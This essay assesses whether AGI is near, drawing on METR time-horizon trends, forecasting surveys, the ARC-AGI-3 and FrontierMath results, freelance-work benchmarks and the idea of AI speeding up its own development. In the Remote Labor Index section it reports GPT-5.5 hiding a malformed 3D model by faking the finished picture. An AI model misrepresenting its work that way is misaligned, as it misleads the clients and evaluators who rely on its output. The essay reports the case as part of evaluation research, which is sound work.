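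Models have improved a great deal since then, but bigger training runs don't explain all of it. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that several runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jump in ability, although progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than before. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the later advance to tools such as code interpreters, which run programs that a model writes. If he is right, ability is less closely tied to computing power than the scaling law led people to expect. But ability could then keep rising even after bigger models stop helping, so forecasters need to account for other sources of progress.

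### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued from trends in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He counts progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, added about another half. The two effects multiply, so together they amount to roughly a tenfold increase each year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes, such as adding tools or time to reason, that let a model use abilities it already has.

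He counted 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of growth from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and compared the improvement to a preschooler becoming a clever high-school student. He expected another three to six by the end of 2027. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that, with a second jump of that size from the high-school level, models could do the work of an AI researcher by then.

The comparison with children is the weak point, because it is an analogy and not a measurement. Under the 2020 law, each 100,000-fold increase in computing power cuts prediction error by 44%. The law does not imply that the second cut will bring as much new ability as the first.

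Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been most accurate on unhobbling, since developers did turn chatbots into agents that reason at length and use tools. He also expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 support this for mathematics but not for lasting memory. His forecast about AI researchers is not due for another year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded in October 2026 at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and that people remain central to the work. That is fast progress towards his forecast, but a researcher's job involves much more than four-hour tasks. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial stake in being right.

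### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures AI progress by how long a task models can complete, based on the time it takes people, rather than by comparing models to schoolchildren. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's chart of time horizons is holding up the global stock market.

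METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with solutions that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

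p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so running it again would not turn many of its failures into successes.

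*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4's was 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

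The doubling time depends on which years are included. METR's first paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Greenblatt calculated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

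A separate index supports slower doubling, around every four months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in METR's sample, a rise of about five points on this scale corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4, according to the Russian trade report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, those rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

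### From two days' work to a month's

Sixteen hours is two working days. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings. The table shows how many months after March 2026 it would take to reach a working month, and a working year of 2,000 hours, at each doubling time.

| Task length and success rate | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
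|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| One month, 80% | 5.8 | 17 | 23 | 41 |
| One year, 50% | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| One year, 80% | 9.4 | 27 | 38 | 66 |

By this calculation, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between January 2027 and March 2028. Much of the talk of AGI by 2027 or 2028 is based on this projection.

Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar. At 80% success, the horizon of the same model, Mythos Preview, is about 3 hours, although Naam reads it as 4. Starting from 3 hours moves the projected date for month-long tasks to between August 2027 and August 2029. A higher standard would delay it further. If the curve through Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% figures also held at 99%, its horizon there would be under four minutes. METR does not report a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it.

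METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same of higher success rates. Requiring more reliability would then delay the forecast date without changing the growth rate. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about ten months. This is a good reply for the overall trend, but individual models can depart from it. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in December 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

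A more serious problem is the uncertain starting point. METR has few long tasks, so when a model solves most of them, the data barely constrain the curve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, which is wider than the extrapolation from two days to a month. David Rein of METR said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The longer trend is much more secure, because a measurement error of this size could not turn 30 seconds into several hours.

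### From test tasks to other work

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would cover only certain software tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them contrived. A program scores them, they involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and mistakes have consequences in few of them, as few require careful use of a limited resource. He also argues that the sample of human testers is very small and drawn from METR's own circle. METR had itself listed the differences between its tasks and real ones, and it accepts that its human times are probably too long because the testers lack the background of someone in the job. Even if such an error made every horizon ten times too long, month-long tasks would arrive only 3.3 doublings later, which is about 13 months at a doubling time of four months.

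METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether other kinds of work follow the same trend, using data of mixed quality on tasks such as driving and operating a computer. It finds similar exponential growth but at very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore complete month-long programming projects while still failing at ten-minute tasks of another kind, and AGI, by most definitions, would not arrive until models had caught up in the slowest areas.

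Evidence from real work is now available, and it shows weaker performance than the tests do. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research task at which their models succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from METR's tests and Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did.

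OpenAI's own figures support a faster trend than Naam's. Its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long by October. The length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Staff may have given better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. So performance on real work seems to lag a long way behind performance on tests, but the length of task agents can do at moderate success rates is growing about as fast as in METR's slowest trend. Naam's case is strongest for work that requires high reliability.

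In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and nobody can check automatically whether a new research direction is good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI forecasts, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result.

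### Whether the trend will last

Marcus's comparison of scaling with Moore's Law also applies to time horizons. Their doubling is an observed trend, and no theory explains why it should continue on schedule. Marcus gives examples of models that fell short of expectations, and according to R&D World, he told an audience in London that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve". But Moore's Law held for more than 50 years before it ended, and the extrapolation to month-long tasks requires the trend to last only one or two more years.

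The data cannot show whether the trend is about to level off. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It has seen no slowdown, so it does not use a curve that levels off. It also notes that the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A sceptic who predicts a plateau therefore has to argue from the causes of growth.

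Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because one of its causes is becoming too expensive to scale as quickly. Much recent progress came from training models by trial and error on checkable problems. While this was a small part of the cost of a model, developers could do ten times as much of it with little effect on the total cost. Once it costs as much as the original training on text, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total several times over. Developers are also running short of text, and Epoch AI has estimated that they will have used up the public stock around 2028. Naam adds a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, the pace depends on continued funding.

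METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, disagrees about the cause and attributes most of that acceleration to the company's use of AI. It saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about possible limits several times during the visit and has no confidence in the conclusion. If METR is right, growth could continue until about November 2027. That is long enough for AI to reach month-long tasks at 50% success if the length of tasks it can complete doubles every four months, but not if it doubles every seven.

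### Surveys and forecasts outside the companies

Surveys give later dates than the trend lines do, but their questions differ so much that the answers are hard to compare. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about "scaling up current approaches", and over three-quarters of respondents thought it unlikely to produce AGI, as Barfield reported. The question didn't include a date, so someone who expects a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could give the same answer as someone who doesn't expect AGI at all.

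The research group AI Impacts did ask for dates, in a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 researchers. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which produced the 2047 date quoted earlier. It asked others about every *occupation*, which produced the 2116 date. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. The direction of change is clearer. Sarma and colleagues note that both median dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations.

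The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition: an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 it asked its panel of experts how likely most of them were to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, was 2047.

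Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has the earliest dates of the four. Its main question is when a single system will pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on two sets of exam and programming questions. The median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and to October 2032 by July. A second question, on "weakly general" AI, leaves out the car and had a median forecast of August 2028. Sarma and colleagues point out that such questions need verifiable criteria, which tends to make the target easier and the date earlier.

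Expert forecasters have a record of underestimating progress on benchmarks. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave an AI an 8.6% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. In another of its surveys, a quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Those forecasts will look far too cautious if OpenAI's proposed solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, holds up.

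People who follow the trends closely have made the same mistake. In January 2026, when the leading model's 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Just over five weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, even allowing for noise in the measurements.

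These errors are a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Models often reach the top of a benchmark well before they can do the work it represents, so an expert who misjudged a score could still be right about when AGI will arrive. Some forecasters have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, depicted models that by late 2026 could complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that it overstates the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold.

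In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their dates much earlier, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world in which Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, another of the most alarmed forecasters and a member of OpenAI's board. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so few of the people who changed their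 forecasts could check it. Cotra herself says the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

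## The argument from test scores

Developers also cite what models can already do as evidence that general intelligence is near. Researchers have built tests that they expected to be hard for machines, and models now match or beat people on several of them. Developers argue that if the barriers critics point to keep falling, little can be left between today's models and general intelligence. Information Age reported that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman posted that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated". A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

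The argument works only if the scores are sound and success on the tests carries over to the many tasks outside them, and critics dispute both conditions.

### ARC-AGI

In the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the puzzles to reward quick learning over stored skill. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first set in December 2024, but the version OpenAI released scored about 3% on the second set, which came out in March 2025. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54% on the second set.

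ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this baseline leaves out everyone who failed, it is harder to beat than the average player.

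GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what the best models can do, but said in the same post that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

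### What the harness changes

The standard harness carries only the notes that the model chooses to keep from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, and it condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for this kind of set-up in July. It reported that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the earliest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again.

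The table shows how much difference this makes. The scores for Sol are from the public games.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with more memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Every level cleared, with Nvidia's harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's complaint was fair. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to test every company's model the same way, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

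Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to The Next Web, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and the site admits that it printed this too. Measured the same way, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain. But the results for Opus 5 suggest that some of the models released before Astra were already much better at these games than their official scores implied. Part of the apparent leap in ability in September came from a change in how much the models could remember.

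The harness matters less to the question of AGI than to the ranking of models, because a model and the software around it can do a job together regardless of how much each contributes. The adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. However, engineers had to supply the memory, and nobody knows in advance what they will have to supply for an unfamiliar task.

OpenAI also changed five figures on its launch page after publishing it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel is less worried, since scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, but he wants companies to say what they changed.

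### FrontierMath and unsolved problems

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its fourth and hardest tier contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch has since corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43. The AGI Society noted that Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

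Open problems are a tougher test than FrontierMath, whose problems all have known answers. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. The Navier–Stokes claim followed on 8 September, and on 6 October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the publication of 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

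Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release four days later. The manuscripts cover 372 problems. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of these completely, and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them. An earlier announcement put the success rate at 45%. The 9% and 45% figures may not measure the same thing because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

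Checking this work is slow, even with software. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. But Lean can't check whether the theorem entered is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. If the formal version accidentally covers only an easy special case, the proof will pass but establish little of the original problem. On 10 October, 42% of the 372 results had complete Lean proofs, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

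Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues regard repairs like these as normal in advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only mistakes found in the first few days.

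A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the one in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT, and that they have stressed that their participation does not certify it.

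Another concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed to have solved the first of the Millennium Prize problem's two parts by proving that the theory is mathematically sound. On 10 November, five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said they were satisfied, having checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code match the problem. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The day before OpenAI's announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised companies not to choose who sees their results first, because doing so leads to unequal access and borrowed reputation.

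Reports from early December, collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, describe a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed a check within 48 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided who would receive its prize for the problem.

So outsiders have confirmed much less than the companies have claimed, but what they have confirmed is beyond what most experts expected by now. It is harder to judge how original the work is. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, calls the result a "very important milestone". He also points out that it builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. He expects the second part of the problem to take much longer because there is no similar earlier work to build on.

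### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A high score means little if the model saw the answers during training. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited the 138 tasks that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct fixes, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentions.

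That percentage means at least 82 faulty tasks. Yet by June Claude Fable 5 was scoring 95.0%, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), which leaves only 25 failures. Fable 5 must therefore have passed at least 57 of the faulty tasks, on which a correct repair can fail. It may have guessed what the tests required, but it could also have passed by remembering the original repairs. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of a benchmark on which its rival Anthropic leads, but Epoch AI is more independent, and it rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

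FrontierMath has had both kinds of flaw. OpenAI paid for the original questions and had access to nearly all of them. This became public only in December 2024. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems. But a wrong answer key usually lowers a good model's score, so these errors do not explain why Astra solved nearly everything in the corrected set.

Solutions to open problems give developers a very good reply to this objection. A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects an argument regardless of who wrote it. Most of the ARC-AGI-3 score is protected in a similar way, because ARC Prize keeps the games behind its official results off the public site. Critics who attribute all of AI's recent results to leaked answers are wrong about the most important ones.

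### What a score measures

Even a sound score may not measure the ability people think it measures. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is only part of human intelligence. Rebecca Johnson said that a high benchmark score shows that a system performs well on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that the system belongs to a different category.

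Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give examples of how a model's score can differ from its ability. In some medical tests, models stayed accurate after researchers removed key information from the questions, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without the X-ray, its score doesn't measure skill at reading X-rays. In another experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back, while models gave confident answers.

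Those findings undermine particular tests, but they don't automatically apply to others. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. In one set-up, Astra could write and run its own programs. It wrote one to find routes through a maze full of guards, added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. It is hard to explain this behaviour as a lucky match with familiar patterns, though whether it amounts to intelligence is a separate question.

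Comparing tests with one another gives better evidence on validity. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general ability, a model that gained 55 points on it should also improve on most other things. The research firm Artificial Analysis ran its own broad set of tests at Astra's launch, and Astra scored exactly the same as the model it replaced. It had improved at long pieces of knowledge work but got worse at banking support and scientific programming. A few days later, after the firm had made its index harder, Astra tied for first place, so the older index may have been too easy to show the improvement. Even so, a model can clearly get better at learning unfamiliar games quickly without improving at everything else.

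### Paid work

Tests built from real jobs come closer to the economic definitions of AGI, but in February 2026 a developer and a critic could each have cited a serious one and reported scores nearly 20 times apart. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of these tests that month in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* On GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's 74% of the time. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

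Much of the difference lies in the tasks. Experts wrote the GDPval tasks for the test. These tasks take people about seven hours, usually result in a document, and come with all the necessary information. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork, such as animations, architectural drawings and product designs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

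The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By the following July, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The leaderboard has no entry for Astra. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the results as a significant improvement in automating freelance work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives a slightly higher early figure for Fable 5. A sixfold rise in nine months is fast, but the agents' budgets and setup changed as well as the models. The first agents had $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its work until approving it.

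More than five projects in six still failed. One client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5 produced an attractive ring whose prongs a jeweller would have found careless. When GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom, it hid a malformed 3D model by faking the finished picture with an image generator. An AI judge that the researchers built was bad at catching such flaws, because checking the work requires opening it in professional software, which the agents do poorly. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Developers who use models to grade other models' work could easily overestimate its quality in the same way.

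The index also complicates forecasts based on time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Models did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer. Every model failed at certain quick jobs, such as transcribing music, while models took minutes to finish coding or digital art that takes people hours.

Critics should not read too much into the low scores either. The projects lean heavily towards images, video and 3D design, where models are weaker than they are with text, so 15.8% is not an estimate of how much office work AI can do. Even a perfect score on any of the three tests would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, without having to consult a client or work within a company. They expect people to spend more time planning, delegating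 and checking. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study of Upwork's own market, is consistent with this so far. It found that demand was shifting, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours of work.

### The sceptics' record

Developers can fairly answer that critics would have dismissed all this as impossible a few years ago. Zvi recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that mathematics used to be strangely hard for LLMs and that people gloated about it. Several sceptics made predictions that readers can now check.

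Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

In May 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to do this is changing mathematics, and the million lines of Lean for Yang–Mills are a good example. Marcus may still be right on a technicality because he specified "arbitrary" proofs, but he overestimated the difficulty.

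Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it expected that machines would continue to need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when they succeeded. It acknowledges that Astra disproved this in less than six months.

Other predictions held. When o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, Chollet expected it to score below 30% on the second set. It scored far lower, though newer models did well on that set within a year. In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. Astra still had a hallucination rate of 51% on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, down from 92%.

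In January 2025, Marcus also predicted that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would remain far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. The same month, Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. The best models released that year completed fewer than 4% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Six cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and someone else might choose different ones. But the failed predictions were mostly about single abilities with a clear right answer, which developers can train for. Marcus has done better when predicting that models would stay unreliable in open-ended work, where nobody can mark the answers automatically. A critic who names another puzzle that AI will never solve will probably be wrong, but the evidence from paid work counts against developers' treating a solved puzzle as proof of general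 competence.

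## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

Developers expect AI to do more and more of the work of AI research. If better AI speeds up that research, which in turn produces better AI, then AI could progress faster than forecasts based on current trends suggest. Many of the people who expect AGI within a year or two rely on some version of this argument.

### From Good to Amodei

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, published the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

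Good's argument starts with a machine that already beats people at everything, so it is about what happens after AGI and can't show that AGI is near. The current version starts earlier, with AI that does part of the research. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thinks each version of Claude could soon build the next without human involvement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

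Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. People disagree about how much help counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Amodei must mean something weaker, perhaps close to what Nick Bostrom, in The Week, called the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term in its weakest sense covers almost any technology, since people have always used tools to make better tools.

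### When a feedback loop accelerates

Tools that help make better tools don't usually lead to explosive growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". The result depends on whether AI improves faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research each month. Let r be the number of times capability doubles whenever the total amount of research doubles. If r is 0.5, each doubling of capability takes two doublings of research, so it needs four times as much research as the previous doubling of capability. The AI works only twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling of capability needs only about 1.4 times as much research as the previous one, and at double the speed it takes about 0.7 times as long. The table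 shows how many months each doubling of capability would take if the first took a year.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, though in practice something would run out first, such as computing power or new ideas to find. With r at 0.5, AI keeps improving, but the fifth doubling takes 16 years even with research fully automated. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because full automation of research leads to an explosion only if r is above 1.

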